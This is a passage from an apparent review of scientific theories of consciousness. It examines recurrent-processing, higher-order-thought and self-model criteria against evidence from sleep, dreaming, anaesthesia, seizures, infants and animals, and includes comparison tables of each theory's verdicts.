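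Sikkens and colleagues give two possible explanations for the surviving response. Long-range feedback may continue weakly, or neurons within the sensory cortex may detect the odd tone through local connections, some of them recurrent. The local explanation is credible because, in one animal experiment, blocking input from a frontal area abolished V1's overall response to surprising images, but the individual neurons that detected those images continued to do so. If this explanation is right and the connections involved are recurrent, an anaesthetised animal can have local recurrence that carries information about a stimulus, which closely resembles Lamme's stage 3. The same review cites recordings from rats in which some long-range communication was at least as strong in NREM sleep as in wakefulness.

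Some effects of context also survive anaesthesia in the visual cortex. Nothdurft, Gallant and Van Essen (1999), in *Response modulation by texture surround in primate area V1*, recorded from 146 cells in anaesthetised macaques. They measured each cell's response to a single line, and then to that line surrounded by others either parallel or perpendicular to it. The surrounding lines changed the response of 112 cells (77%). Thirty-five cells (24%) responded more strongly when the surrounding lines were perpendicular, which makes the central line stand out to a human viewer.

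Much of the general weakening began as soon as the cells responded, so it may not require recurrence. But the difference between the two surrounds began 15 to 20 milliseconds later, which leaves time for signals from neighbouring cells or higher areas. Neurons in V1 of anaesthetised macaques can also signal which side of an edge an object lies on. This effect is an especially difficult problem for Lamme, because it probably depends on feedback or sideways connections and helps the brain separate objects from their background.

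Some effects that track perception in awake animals are less clearly the result of recurrent processing. Flashing a picture to one eye can make a picture shown to the other eye disappear from view. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, found a small matching change in V1 activity in both awake and anaesthetised macaques. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* reports much stronger suppression in 127 cells from five anaesthetised mice. Inhibition between the two eyes' signals could explain both results, so they are better evidence against treating this suppression as a marker of consciousness than against Lamme's theory.

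Generalised convulsive seizures and absence seizures are more extreme cases, with plentiful recurrence in both. In a convulsive seizure, neurons across both hemispheres excite one another and fire in step, while the person is unresponsive and normally remembers nothing. In an absence seizure, activity circulates between the cortex and the thalamus about three times a second, usually for around ten seconds. The person stares, then carries on as if nothing had happened.

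Convulsive seizures are a better counterexample than absence seizures to the claim that recurrent processing alone is enough for consciousness. Some people still follow simple commands during absence seizures, so calling them unconscious is riskier. Even in convulsive seizures, people might have experiences that they later forget, because seizures disrupt memory.

None of these cases is decisive alone, but together they make it very unlikely that recurrent activity is sufficient for consciousness regardless of its kind or where in the cortex it occurs. Someone defending the unqualified criterion would have to hold that experience occurs during deep slow waves, convulsive seizures and isoflurane anaesthesia but leaves no trace.

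### Only recurrence that organises a scene

Lamme already gave a narrower criterion in his 2020 paper. He accepts that some interactions between neighbouring features occur in anaesthetised animals, but places the transition to consciousness at *perceptual organisation*, the grouping of features into objects against a background. The effects that Nothdurft and colleagues found are too simple to meet this criterion. Slow waves and seizures do not meet it either, because they do not organise features at all.

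The narrower criterion predicts that signals organising a scene will disappear in every unconscious state, as they did in the 1998 experiment, and that dreams will involve such signals. Normal figure-ground activity in an unconscious animal would be strong evidence against it. The neurons that assign edges to objects already come close to providing such evidence, and Lamme would have to say that they perform only an early step in organising the scene.

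With this repair, recurrence is now only the means by which the brain organises a scene, and whether a person is conscious depends mainly on that organisation. The revised theory also fits vision better than pain or a passing thought, which have no obvious figure and background. Sikkens and colleagues similarly suggest that only some feedback pathways matter, but they cannot yet name them. Researchers need to identify these pathways before testing the theory, because otherwise they could exclude any pathway that turned out to be active in an unconscious person.

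### Recurrence in a suitably aroused brain

Another repair relies on the background conditions that Lamme already allows for, such as arousal from the brainstem. These conditions are not unique to his theory. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, quotes David Chalmers's influential definition of a neural correlate, which says that a state of a neural system is sufficient for an experience "under conditions C".

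The repair is only as informative as its account of those conditions. Requiring wakefulness is too strong, because dreamers are conscious while asleep. Requiring high levels of the brain's arousal chemicals raises a similar problem. Noradrenaline and serotonin are low in REM sleep, when people often dream. Acetylcholine is high in REM sleep, but requiring it also seems too strong, because it is low in NREM sleep and more than half of awakenings from N2, a stage of NREM, yield a report of experience.

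A condition that varies from one part of the cortex to another would fit better. For example, recurrence might produce experience only where neurons aren't repeatedly falling silent. This predicts that a sleeper will dream when slow waves weaken over the posterior hot zone, even if they stay strong elsewhere. It also predicts that recurrence in the hot zone won't be enough while slow waves there remain strong. Studies that wake sleepers and ask whether they were dreaming mostly support the first prediction. But then the added condition, rather than recurrence, would distinguish dreaming from dreamless sleep.

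### Feedback that reaches the cell body

The last repair to the criterion concerns individual neurons. The large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex have a long branch, the apical dendrite, that extends towards the surface. Feedback arrives mainly near its far end, while much of the feedforward input arrives closer to the cell body. The feedback signal has to travel down the branch to affect what the cell does.

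Hayat and colleagues suggest that anaesthesia may block this step. In 2020 Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum reported evidence for this in mice. When they used light to stimulate the far ends of these dendrites, the cell bodies responded in waking animals, but the effect largely disappeared under anaesthesia. Feedback could therefore reach a brain area under anaesthesia but have little influence on its output.

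This makes the criterion more specific by requiring returning signals to combine with incoming ones inside the same cells. The criterion predicts that dendrites will be coupled to cell bodies in wakefulness and in dreams, including dreams under ketamine, and uncoupled in dreamless sleep without experience. It also explains how an unconscious brain could contain active loops, because neurons can excite one another through connections near the cell body.

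REM sleep would be the most revealing test. The weak alpha–beta response suggests that feedback has little effect on how the sleeping brain processes outside sounds, but under this proposal dreaming requires coupled cells somewhere. Coupling would therefore have to differ between areas, or between signals from outside and signals from within. Researchers can't yet measure coupling directly in sleeping people and compare it with their reports, so the proposal is promising but largely untested on the cases this report covers.

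### Verdicts on the human states

The table compares two versions of the theory. The broad version treats any recurrence in the cortex as sufficient for consciousness. The narrow version requires recurrence that organises perceptual content, in cortex where feedback can take effect. The table includes the vegetative state because Sikkens and colleagues cite evidence that these patients have weaker feedback but normal feedforward signals, though other work disputes this.

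| State | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Correct | Correct |
| NREM sleep, no experience reported | Probable false positive, because loops sustain the slow waves | Probably correct, unless the sleeper forgot an experience |
| Dreaming in NREM or REM sleep | Correct, but only because it counts nearly every living cortex as conscious | Untested, because the recordings measured responses to sounds and not to dreams |
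| Propofol or sevoflurane, no experience reported | Probable false positive, judging by recurrence in anaesthetised animals | Probably correct, though some signals about objects survive in animals given similar drugs |
| Dreaming on ketamine | Correct | Untested; a false negative if frontal feedback is also required |
| Vegetative state | Counts the patient as conscious if any cortical loops remain | No verdict, because some patients are conscious and the evidence on feedback is disputed |
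| Absence seizure | Possible false positive, but the person may be partly conscious | Unclear, because some people still respond to simple commands |
| Generalised convulsive seizure | Probable false positive | Probably correct, because firing in step leaves little room for organised content |

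## Higher-order representation as the criterion

Higher-order theorists think that a perception is conscious only if the person is aware of having it, and that no amount of perceptual processing, recurrent or otherwise, is enough on its own. If they are right, a sleeper's brain could separate a figure from its background without the sleeper experiencing anything.

Higher-order theorists start from the observation that many mental states seem to occur both with and without consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives the example of someone who drives while deep in conversation and then "comes to", having been unaware of the road he has just travelled. He must have seen the road in some sense, because he avoided the obstacles. Higher-order theorists say that he saw it unconsciously, since he was not aware of seeing it. Their opponents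 can reply that he saw it consciously and forgot at once.

### From awareness to a higher-order thought

The main premise is the *transitivity principle*, which says that a conscious mental state is one that its subject is aware of being in. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) regard this as common sense. They argue that if someone were wholly unaware of being in pain, we would not call the pain conscious.

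Awareness of a mental state makes that state conscious only if the awareness seems direct, not inferred from evidence. If a trusted friend tells a woman that she is jealous, she may believe it without her jealousy becoming conscious. She must also be aware of *herself* as being jealous, since being aware of someone else's pain does not make that pain conscious.

The argument for the theory then runs as follows:

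1. A mental state is conscious when its subject is aware, in this direct way, of herself as being in it.
2. To be aware of something is to have a mental state that represents it.
3. So a state is conscious when the subject has a further state that represents her as being in it.
4. This further state is a thought and not a perception.

David Rosenthal, who has defended the theory since 1986, argues that people are aware of their own mental states through thoughts rather than an inner sense. He points out that people have no sense organ for their mental states, and that being aware of seeing red adds no extra colour to the experience. A thought such as "I am seeing red" would be enough, and it represents the experience as one's own.

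Weisberg and Rosenthal treat the transitivity principle as a way of specifying what a theory has to explain, before any theorising begins. But the principle already implies that if the woman in Block's example was in no way aware of hearing the pneumatic drill before noon, her hearing was unconscious until then. Applied to sleep, it settles in advance whether a sleeper can have an experience that she is unaware of having, which ought to stay an open question. The principle rules out such experiences, just as Searle's definition ruled out experience in dreamless sleep.

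### Why the higher-order thought can be unconscious

The theory seems to lead to an infinite regress. If a perception is conscious only when a thought accompanies it, and that thought must be conscious too, the person needs a third state to represent the thought, then a fourth, and so on.

Rosenthal answers that the higher-order thought is usually unconscious. The transitivity principle requires a person to be aware of her perception, but not of the thought that makes her aware of it. Explaining consciousness by unconscious representation isn't circular, because experiments with masked arrows show that the brain can represent things unconsciously.

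Suppose someone is looking at a tomato. She has a perception of red and an unconscious thought that she is seeing red, so she consciously sees red. If she turns her attention from the tomato to her own experience, she has a third state that represents this thought and makes it conscious. This is introspection, and the theory does not require it for ordinary experience. A dreamer can therefore have the necessary thoughts without reflecting on her dream or realising that it is one.

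A critic might still ask why thinking about a perception makes it conscious, when thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that the thought must attribute a state to oneself, and a rock is not a state that anyone can be in. A person can be in a liver state, but they suggest that liver states cannot trigger the right kind of direct awareness. These replies limit what the theory applies to, but they do not explain how the thought adds experience to an unconscious perception. Without that explanation, the theory remains open to counterexamples such as a two-stage computer program in which one stage represents the state of the other.

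### Actual thoughts and available thoughts

Rosenthal holds that the higher-order thought must actually occur. In work from 1996 to 2005, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that a perception only has to be *available* to cause one, because experience is so rich. Someone looking down on a city from a tower seems to see hundreds of trees, cars and windows at once, and it is hard to believe that she has a separate thought about each perception.

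Carruthers also tried to explain why availability would matter. He thought that what a mental state represents depends partly on which systems in the mind can use it. Once a perception of green is available to the system that understands mental states, it also represents *seeming* green, which gives it a subjective side.

Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that people take in less detail than they think, and that they can represent a grove of trees as a group. They also object that being disposed to see something is different from seeing it, so being disposed to become aware of a perception does not make anyone aware of it. Carruthers no longer holds any higher-order theory, but he still prefers the dispositional version to Rosenthal's.

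Sleep seems to give Rosenthal another objection to the view that consciousness depends only on a disposition to think about one's own experiences. A person in deep sleep keeps this disposition, just as she keeps the ability to speak French, so the view appears to imply that every dreamless sleeper is conscious.

The reply is that the theory applies only to mental states that are occurring now. A dreamless sleeper may still be able to have thoughts about her perceptions, just as someone who knows French keeps that ability while she is silent. But if she has no perceptions, there are none for such thoughts to make conscious.

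This reply is incomplete, because a sleeping brain still responds to sounds. If someone says the sleeper's name, her auditory cortex represents it, and she might become aware of hearing it if the sound woke her. Carruthers could say that the sound is not yet available to higher-order thought. He suggested that conscious perceptions are held in a special short-term memory store from which they can cause higher-order thoughts directly, whereas this sound can do so only by first waking her.

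The dispositional version can therefore avoid counting every sleeper as conscious, but only if "available" means available to the brain in its present condition. That condition is hard to define, because shifting attention changes the brain, as waking does. Most people are unaware of the feeling in their left foot until someone mentions it. Carruthers would need to explain why that feeling can be available even though noticing it requires a shift of attention, while a sound that requires waking up is not. The answer probably depends on what the memory store contains in each case, which nobody has measured in sleepers.

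### Why the test needs a location

Rosenthal's version classifies a dreamless sleeper as unconscious if she has no suitable higher-order thought. This is correct if she truly has no experience, but it does not yet provide a test. The higher-order thoughts are themselves unconscious, so even a waking person cannot report them directly. Researchers could infer that a sleeper had no such thought from her report of no experience, but they already use that report to classify her as unconscious, so the theory would pass no matter how her brain worked during sleep.

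To test the theory, researchers must know where in the brain these thoughts occur, then check whether that area is active in dreams and inactive when people have no experience. Many higher-order theorists place the thoughts in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, particularly in its upper outer part, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Others place them further back. The choice of location affects what the theory predicts for almost every state except ordinary wakefulness.

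### The dispute over anaesthesia

In *General and specific consciousness* (2013), Mehta and Mashour used anaesthesia to argue for a first-order theory. On their view, a perception is conscious when it represents the world and is directly available for forming beliefs, making plans and choosing actions. The person does not have to represent the perception itself.

They distinguish *general* consciousness, which makes a state conscious at all, from *specific* consciousness, which makes it an experience of red and not, say, of green or pain. They also divide the brain into sensory systems, which detect particular features, and post-sensory systems, which include prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex and parts of the thalamus. Their theory predicts that damage to post-sensory systems will impair consciousness in general, whereas damage to a sensory system will remove only a specific kind of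 experience.

For general consciousness, they cite a study in which networks for basic vision and hearing survived deep sedation with propofol, and other studies in which communication between frontal and parietal areas declined. Across eight anaesthetics, reduced activity in the thalamus was more closely associated with anaesthesia than changes anywhere else. For specific consciousness, they rely on evidence from people who are awake. Damage to V4, a visual area, removes colour vision, and damage to V5 severely impairs the perception of motion. They know of no damage to post-sensory areas that removes one kind of experience and leaves the rest.

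Gennaro (2018), in *Anesthesia and Consciousness*, argues that much of the same evidence supports higher-order thoughts. If unconsciousness comes from losing the thoughts that post-sensory areas produce, we would expect anaesthetics to disrupt those areas and leave basic sensory processing intact. He also cites studies in which propofol disrupted parietal connections more than frontal ones and weakened the links between the posterior cingulate cortex and a structure deep in the brain. He concludes that the thoughts behind ordinary experience occur mainly in areas between the early sensory cortex and the prefrontal cortex, and that the prefrontal cortex may be necessary only for introspection.

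Gennaro also objects that availability cannot make a perception conscious, and asks how an unconscious perception could "know" that an anaesthetic had cut it off. This part of his argument is weak, because the perception does not have to "know" anything to become unavailable if the drug blocks the route from sensory cortex to the systems that guide action.

As Mehta and Mashour acknowledge, anaesthesia can't settle the dispute, because both theories predict that disrupting post-sensory areas will cause unconsciousness. Their case against higher-order theory rests on evidence about specific experiences. They argue that if the higher-order thought even partly determines what an experience is like, damage to some post-sensory area should remove one kind of experience and leave the rest. They concede that a higher-order theorist could avoid this objection by holding that the thought makes a perception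 conscious but the perception alone determines what the experience is like. Gennaro holds that both contribute to what it is like. His view fits the effects of damage to V4 and V5, but he would still have to explain why nobody has found similar effects from post-sensory damage.

Both sides also assume that anaesthetised people are unconscious. Gennaro cites the loss of frontal feedback under both ketamine and propofol. But unresponsive people on ketamine are usually dreaming, so a change that both drugs cause is poor evidence of where the thoughts required for experience are located.

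### Whether moving the thoughts weakens the test

Gennaro has some reasons, independent of the evidence from anaesthesia, for looking outside the prefrontal cortex. Extensive prefrontal damage, even a lobotomy, does not eliminate experience, and one study found little prefrontal activity in people absorbed in a film. Studies of how people think about their own and other people's minds point to areas such as the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and the anterior and posterior cingulate cortex, so these are reasonable places to start looking for thoughts about mental states.

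But his anaesthesia evidence does not show that the prefrontal cortex is uninvolved. Some of it concerns signals that travel from frontal to parietal areas, so the higher-order thoughts could depend on the frontal areas. The propofol study that found greater disruption in parietal areas also found weaker interactions among all the association areas it examined.

Relocating the thoughts also makes the theory harder to refute. Gennaro's list covers much of the cortex outside the basic sensory areas, so a theorist who finds one area quiet in a conscious person can attribute the thoughts to another. Other theories also expect some of these areas to matter, so finding that they go quiet in unconscious people would not favour higher-order theory over them. Mehta and Mashour make refutation similarly difficult by suggesting that consciousness may need many post-sensory systems working together,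 with no single one essential.

A fair test would first choose a brain area using studies of how people think about their own minds, and only then examine its activity in sleep and anaesthesia. The anterior cingulate is a promising candidate because it is very active in REM sleep and less active in NREM sleep. The posterior cingulate and precuneus, which Gennaro also mentions, are relatively inactive in REM sleep on average.

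### The argument from dreams

The philosopher Miguel Ángel Sebastián, in *Not a HOT Dream*, uses dreams to argue that higher-order theory gives false negatives. ("HOT" stands for "higher-order thought".) He assumes the theory and derives a contradiction:

1. Consciousness depends on the kind of access that lets people report their experiences.
2. For visual experiences, that access depends on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.
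3. So this area is necessary for conscious visual experience.
4. People have conscious visual experiences in REM sleep.
5. The area is deactivated in REM sleep.
6. So the area is not necessary for conscious visual experience.

Since (3) and (6) conflict, Sebastián rejects the first premise. He attributes it to Rosenthal, who wrote that a person able to communicate can report a mental state if and only if it is conscious.

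The second premise comes from an experiment that Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham published in 2006. They briefly showed people a square or a diamond, then a mask, and asked which shape had appeared and whether they had seen it or were guessing. At two gaps between the shape and the mask, people identified the shape equally well, but they more often said they had seen it when the gap was longer. The only brain area that was more active at the longer gap was in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Rosenthal took this as a reason to explore whether higher-order thoughts occur there.

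Sebastián supports the fifth premise with blood-flow studies in which this region was less active in REM sleep than in wakefulness. In one study, the researchers checked that the sleepers remembered dreaming when they woke.

### Replies about where the thoughts are

Higher-order theorists can reject the second premise. Weisberg (2014), in *Sweet dreams are made of this?*, doubts that the theory requires any particular anatomy. Ivanowich (2014), in *The DLPFC is not a NCHOT*, proposes that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex might instead produce a judgement of confidence about what the shape was, and that the thoughts that make experiences conscious might occur elsewhere.

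Sebastián, in *I Cannot Tell You (Everything) About My Dreams*, replies that participants were equally accurate at both gaps, so the sensory signals were probably equally strong and the decision equally hard. He also asks why, if the higher-order thoughts are elsewhere in the brain, the scans found no difference there. Ivanowich and Weisberg point out that participants were also conscious of many other things, such as the screen and the sounds in the room, so one more higher-order thought might be too small a change to detect. Sebastián thinks this unlikely because participants were paying attention to the shape.

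His reply about accuracy does not rule out Ivanowich's proposal. Two people can be equally accurate but differ in confidence, and the experiment's second question was close to a question about confidence. The experiment therefore shows where in the brain the judgement of having seen something may occur, but it is weaker evidence about where experience, or the thought that supposedly creates it, occurs.

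A higher-order theorist could also place the thoughts in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex during wakefulness and elsewhere during dreams. Sebastián objects that the brain would have two mechanisms for the same job and argues that dreams have no function that would explain the second one. This is a good objection to a special dreaming mechanism, but it doesn't apply to Gennaro, who would place the thoughts outside the prefrontal cortex in both states.

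### Replies about activity in the dreaming brain

The fifth premise is that the area is less active in REM sleep, not that it is inactive. Weisberg argues that enough activity remains for some higher-order thoughts, particularly if dreams are less detailed than waking experience.

Sebastián answers that higher-order theorists already describe waking experience as sparse. In an experiment by George Sperling, people briefly saw a grid of twelve letters and could name only a few, although they felt that they had seen them all. Some higher-order theorists say these people experienced letter-like shapes without experiencing which letters they were. If waking experience is that sparse, dreams would have to be much sparser, which is hard to reconcile with reports of vivid dreams.

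This answer assumes that activity in the area rises and falls with the number of higher-order thoughts. The area also contributes to planning, working memory and voluntary control, all of which are weak in dreams. A drop in its total activity might come mostly from these abilities being weaker. Blood flow averaged over minutes cannot distinguish that from a drop in the number of higher-order thoughts.

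Lau has a different defence, in which the prefrontal cortex judges whether sensory activity is a real signal or noise. He thinks we dream because it does this badly in REM sleep and mistakes noise for perception. If a malfunctioning system can still produce the necessary judgements, reduced activity does not show that the system is unnecessary, so (6) does not follow from (4) and (5). Sebastián accepts that this would block his argument, but asks Lau to explain why seeing was accompanied by more activity in the 2006 experiment when dreaming is accompanied by less.

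Comparisons within the same stage of sleep are more informative than comparisons between REM sleep and wakefulness. In Siclari and colleagues' 2017 experiments, activity at the back of the brain accompanied having an experience, and extra frontal activity accompanied recalling its content. This supports Sebastián's suspicion that the frontal areas matter more for access and report than for experience. The result is less of a problem for Gennaro, because the region linked to having an experience extends into the precuneus and posterior cingulate.

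### Replies about whether dreams are conscious

The most radical reply is to deny the fourth premise. In 1976 Daniel Dennett suggested that dreams might be unconscious processes that load memories, so that when a person wakes, she seems to remember having had experiences. Rosenthal leaned towards a similar view in conversation with Sebastián. A higher-order thought on waking could make the remembered content conscious for the first time.

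Sebastián answers with lucid dreams, in which people know that they are dreaming. In 1981 Stephen LaBerge and colleagues reported that trained sleepers could signal that they had become lucid by making agreed eye movements, while recordings showed uninterrupted REM sleep. In a later experiment, lucid dreamers either held their breath or breathed rapidly, and marked the start and end with eye signals. They reported doing this nine times, and each time a judge correctly identified the breathing pattern from the recordings. Sleepers who can report their dreams while they are having them are almost certainly conscious.

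Early studies found more frontal activity during lucid dreams than during ordinary REM sleep, and preliminary scans suggested that this included the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. This helps higher-order theory, because its defenders could accept that lucid dreams are conscious while denying that ordinary dreams are.

Sebastián defends ordinary dreams with evidence from eye movements. One sleeper's eyes moved up and down in REM sleep, and when researchers woke him, he said he had been climbing ladders and looking up and down. Patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who act out their dreams, usually look towards whatever they seem to be reaching for. This is good evidence that dream content arises during sleep and isn't invented on waking. It doesn't show that the content is conscious at the time, because higher-order theorists think unconscious perceptions can also guide movement, as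 in the distracted driver.

It is still implausible to deny that ordinary dreams are conscious. Dreamers describe feeling fear, seeing colours and hearing voices, and it would be strange if all of this became conscious only when a dreamer realised that she was dreaming. The theory itself gives no reason to draw the line there, because it does not require introspection for consciousness. A higher-order theorist who accepts reports of seeing a masked shape also needs a reason, other than saving the theory, to reject dream reports made seconds after waking.

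Sebastián's argument makes it unlikely that ordinary visual experience requires *strong* activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. It does not refute higher-order theory in general. He accepts that it does not affect any version, including Carruthers's, that does not tie consciousness to the cognitive access that lets people report their experiences.

### A thought about a state that does not exist

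A representation can be wrong. Weisberg and Rosenthal describe three people who each have the higher-order thought "I am seeing red":

| What is happening in the visual system | Higher-order thought | Experience, according to Weisberg and Rosenthal |
|---|---|---|
| A perception of red | "I am seeing red" | Like seeing red |
| A perception of green | "I am seeing red" | Like seeing red |
| No visual perception at all | "I am seeing red" | Like seeing red |

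The last case is awkward because the theory began as an account of what makes a perception conscious, and this case involves no perception, so the higher-order thought alone seems to produce the experience.

Weisberg and Rosenthal hold that consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears. They accept that a person can be aware of a mental state that does not exist, in the sense that Macbeth is aware of a dagger. Rosenthal gives the example of dental patients who feel pain during drilling although the relevant nerve is dead. Once the dentist explains this, they feel only vibration. But the patients' fear might have produced a real pain signal elsewhere in the brain, so the example does not establish that a thought alone is enough for conscious pain. Block adds that pain is awful, and that it is hard to see why merely thinking one is in pain should be awful too.

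Higher-order theorists have responded differently to the possibility of a higher-order thought without a target. Gennaro requires both the thought and its target, so on his view there is no conscious state in this case. Richard Brown holds that the higher-order representation is itself the experience. Others avoid the problem by making the representation part of the conscious state, so that it cannot occur alone.

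The disagreement affects what researchers should look for in sleep and anaesthesia. A sleeper with no sensory activity could still be having a vivid experience if the higher-order thought alone is sufficient, but not if its target is also necessary. The versions would also disagree about a sleeper who reported awareness without content, since it is unclear what perception her higher-order thought would be about. Researchers could test the versions against each other by studying a sleeper who had the thought but showed no matching sensory activity, but to find one they would again need to know where the thoughts occur.

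### Infants and animals

A thought such as "I am seeing red" seems to require the concept of seeing. Newborn babies and most animals may have no concepts of mental states, and researchers have disagreed about whether even chimpanzees do. If babies and dogs lack such concepts, higher-order thought theory implies that a crying baby and an injured dog feel nothing. Most people would regard both results as false negatives.

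Carruthers accepted that his theory excluded many animals, and thought that we attribute experience to them partly because we imagine ourselves in their place. Gennaro rejects the exclusion and argues that simpler concepts are enough for conscious experience. Rhesus monkeys competing for food seem to take account of what others can see and hear. When another bird has watched a scrub jay hide food, the jay comes back alone and hides it somewhere else.

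These animals might only be tracking where others are looking, which does not require an idea of experience. Even if they do understand other minds, that would not show that they represent their *own* perceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dilemma about attributing a concept of seeing to animals. A concept that means only "having green in one's line of sight" is simple enough for many animals, but it isn't about a mental state, and a concept that is about a mental state is harder to attribute to them.

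The brain evidence about infants is similarly inconclusive. Block noted that low frontal activity in newborns may mean they have no higher-order thoughts. *Novel Insights into the Social Functions of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Grossmann, 2025) reviews evidence that part of the infant prefrontal cortex is already involved in perceiving other people and connecting with them. This evidence is a reason not to assume that the whole region is inactive in infancy, but it doesn't show that babies think about their own perceptions.

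Excluding animals also limits tests of the theory. If monkeys never have higher-order thoughts, the theory classifies them as unconscious both awake and under anaesthesia. Differences between the two conditions, such as the loss of figure-ground signals in V1 under anaesthesia, then couldn't count for or against the theory. A theorist who uses animal experiments as evidence has to accept that waking animals are conscious.

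### Verdicts on the human states

The table applies Rosenthal's version, in which the thought must actually occur. "Frontal" means that the thoughts depend on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

| State | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and attentive | Correct | The person can say what she is experiencing, which suggests that she has the necessary thoughts |
| Awake and absorbed in a film | Correct, or a false negative if the thoughts are frontal | One study found little prefrontal activity |
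| NREM sleep, no experience reported | Correct if she had no experience and no higher-order thought | A report of nothing cannot show whether either occurred |
| Ordinary dreaming | Probable false negative if the thoughts are frontal; otherwise untested | The frontal area is less active in REM sleep, though some activity remains |
| Lucid dreaming | Probably correct | The dreamer reports her own state, and frontal activity seems to increase |
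| Propofol, no experience reported | Probably correct | Post-sensory areas lose much of their communication, but first-order theories predict the same result |
| Dreaming on ketamine | Untested | Frontal feedback falls, but this does not show whether the dreamer has higher-order thoughts |
| Signalling pain during anaesthesia | Correct | She is reporting her own state, even if she later forgets it |
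| Vegetative state, following commands in a recording | Probably correct | She can imagine something on request, although this is less direct evidence than a report of pain |
| Vegetative state, no response | No verdict | Neither her behaviour nor the recordings show whether she has higher-order thoughts |
| Newborn baby, awake | Probable false negative if the thought requires a concept of experience | Simpler concepts might be enough, but nobody has shown that newborns apply them to their own perceptions |

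## Self-reference and self-models as the criterion

Rosenthal's higher-order theory needs two mental states, a perception and a separate thought about it, and it gets into difficulty when one occurs without the other. Some philosophers avoid this by holding that a conscious state represents itself. Other theorists also put the self at the centre of consciousness but mean something different by it. We can separate three claims:

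- *Self-representation*: a mental state is conscious if and only if it represents itself.
- *Self-modelling*: a system is conscious if and only if it has a model of itself, or of its own attention.
- *Self-referring loop*: a system is conscious if and only if it runs a process that refers to itself, including to that very act of referring.

A system can satisfy one of these without the others. A brain that tracks its body's posture has a model of itself, even if none of its states represents itself. The sentence "This sentence has five words" refers to itself but does not model a system.

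### States that represent themselves

In 1874 Franz Brentano argued that someone who hears a tone is also aware of hearing it, and that the hearing and the awareness are a single mental act. Kriegel defends a modern version in *The Three Circles of Consciousness*. He thinks every conscious state includes an awareness of itself, which usually stays at the edge of attention, like the feeling of the soles of one's shoes. It moves to the centre of attention when a person introspects.

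In Gennaro's version, a conscious state is a complex made up of a perception and an unconscious thought about that perception. Critics ask whether this differs from Rosenthal's theory only in where it draws the boundary of the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kriegel answers that a real psychological process must integrate the parts, so that the whole has effects that the parts would not have separately. For example, recognising a rabbit in an ambiguous drawing changes how the lines look. Perhaps the concept of experience can combine with a perception in a similar way.

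A sleeper's brain meets this criterion only if it contains an integrated state that represents both itself and something else. Because such a state represents itself, its target always exists, which removes one of the problems for Rosenthal. But the philosopher Vincent Picciuto pointed out that a perception of green could still combine with the judgement "I am seeing yellow". He proposed that the higher-order part quotes the perception instead of describing it, so the two cannot disagree.

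Gennaro also doubts that people are always peripherally aware of their experiences. Someone absorbed in putting together a bookcase seems to be aware only of the bookcase. Kriegel can reply that awareness at the edge of attention is easy to overlook. Neither can settle this by introspecting, because introspection brings the awareness to the centre of attention and so changes what they are trying to observe.

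### Systems that model themselves

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that people experience themselves as selves because their brains build a model of the whole organism and they cannot recognise it as a model. In *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?* (2013), he looks for the simplest form of this experience, which he calls *minimal phenomenal selfhood*. In 2009 he and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke proposed three features of it: identifying with one's body as a whole, being located in space and time, and having a perspective. Metzinger offers this as an account of self-consciousness, so treating it as a criterion for all consciousness goes further than he does.

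In the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory of consciousness, the brain uses a simplified model of attention to help control it, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement. The model leaves out the neurons and signals involved, and people who rely on it conclude that they have an inner awareness of things. A brain meets Graziano's criterion if it has information about its own attention; attending to something is not enough.

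### Loops that refer to themselves

Douglas Hofstadter argued in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) that an "I" arises when a brain has symbols rich enough to represent its own activity, and these representations in turn affect that activity. Perlis, in *Consciousness as Self-Function*, tries to say more exactly what kind of loop is required. An agent *strongly* refers to itself by doing something if:

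1. it models its own performance of the action;
2. this modelling is part of the action;
3. the model includes the fact that it is part of the action.

Someone who says "I am now speaking English" comes close, because she refers to her own act of speaking. Perlis contrasts this with a robot called Ralph that stores the sentence "Ralph is American". Ralph has information about Ralph, but nothing yet connects the name to the robot that is using it.

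Perlis thinks that intelligent agents need strong self-reference to meet deadlines. Suppose an agent called Ralph must order a new arm within 24 hours. He has to limit the time he spends deciding how, but monitoring that time also takes time, and so does monitoring the monitoring. Perlis proposes that Ralph treat all this as one process that includes its own monitoring. The argument shows that strong self-reference could be useful, but not that it is required, since a timer that cut off all deliberation after an hour would also work. It also does not show that an agent with strong self-reference would have experiences.

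He also argues that pain requires someone to feel it. This is true if it means that every pain belongs to a subject, but the theory depends on the stronger claim that the subject represents the pain as her own. A newborn's pain belongs to the newborn whether or not she represents it as her own.

Perlis admits that his three conditions are rough. He suggests that the loop may run in a few milliseconds and that it requires a memory of what the agent was doing a moment before. He also distinguishes it from ordinary introspection, and notes that engineers have built many introspective machines, none of them conscious. (Whether simple self-monitoring programs meet the criterion is a question for the next section.)

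### Dreams without a body

The three claims are true of all consciousness only if every experience involves the relevant kind of self. Dreams provide the first test. Metzinger quotes a dreamer who was thinking about an examination and saw an open book and "nothing else". In such a *bodiless dream*, the dreamer has no arms, legs or bodily sensations but still seems to be present as someone who thinks and sees.

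Some people also report having no body during out-of-body experiences. Metzinger cites a review of six studies in which an average of 31% of people with these experiences described themselves as "pure consciousness" without a body. The figures ranged from 7% to 80%, probably in part because the question is unclear. A person who felt located at a single point might tick "no body", "a point in space" or both.

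People who can't remember having a body in a dream may still have had one. *Post-Amputation Pain Is Associated with the Recall of an Impaired Body Representation* analysed the answers of 2,156 amputees, of whom 22% could never remember what their bodies had been like in their dreams. Many of them may have paid no attention to their bodies while dreaming, as people often do when awake.

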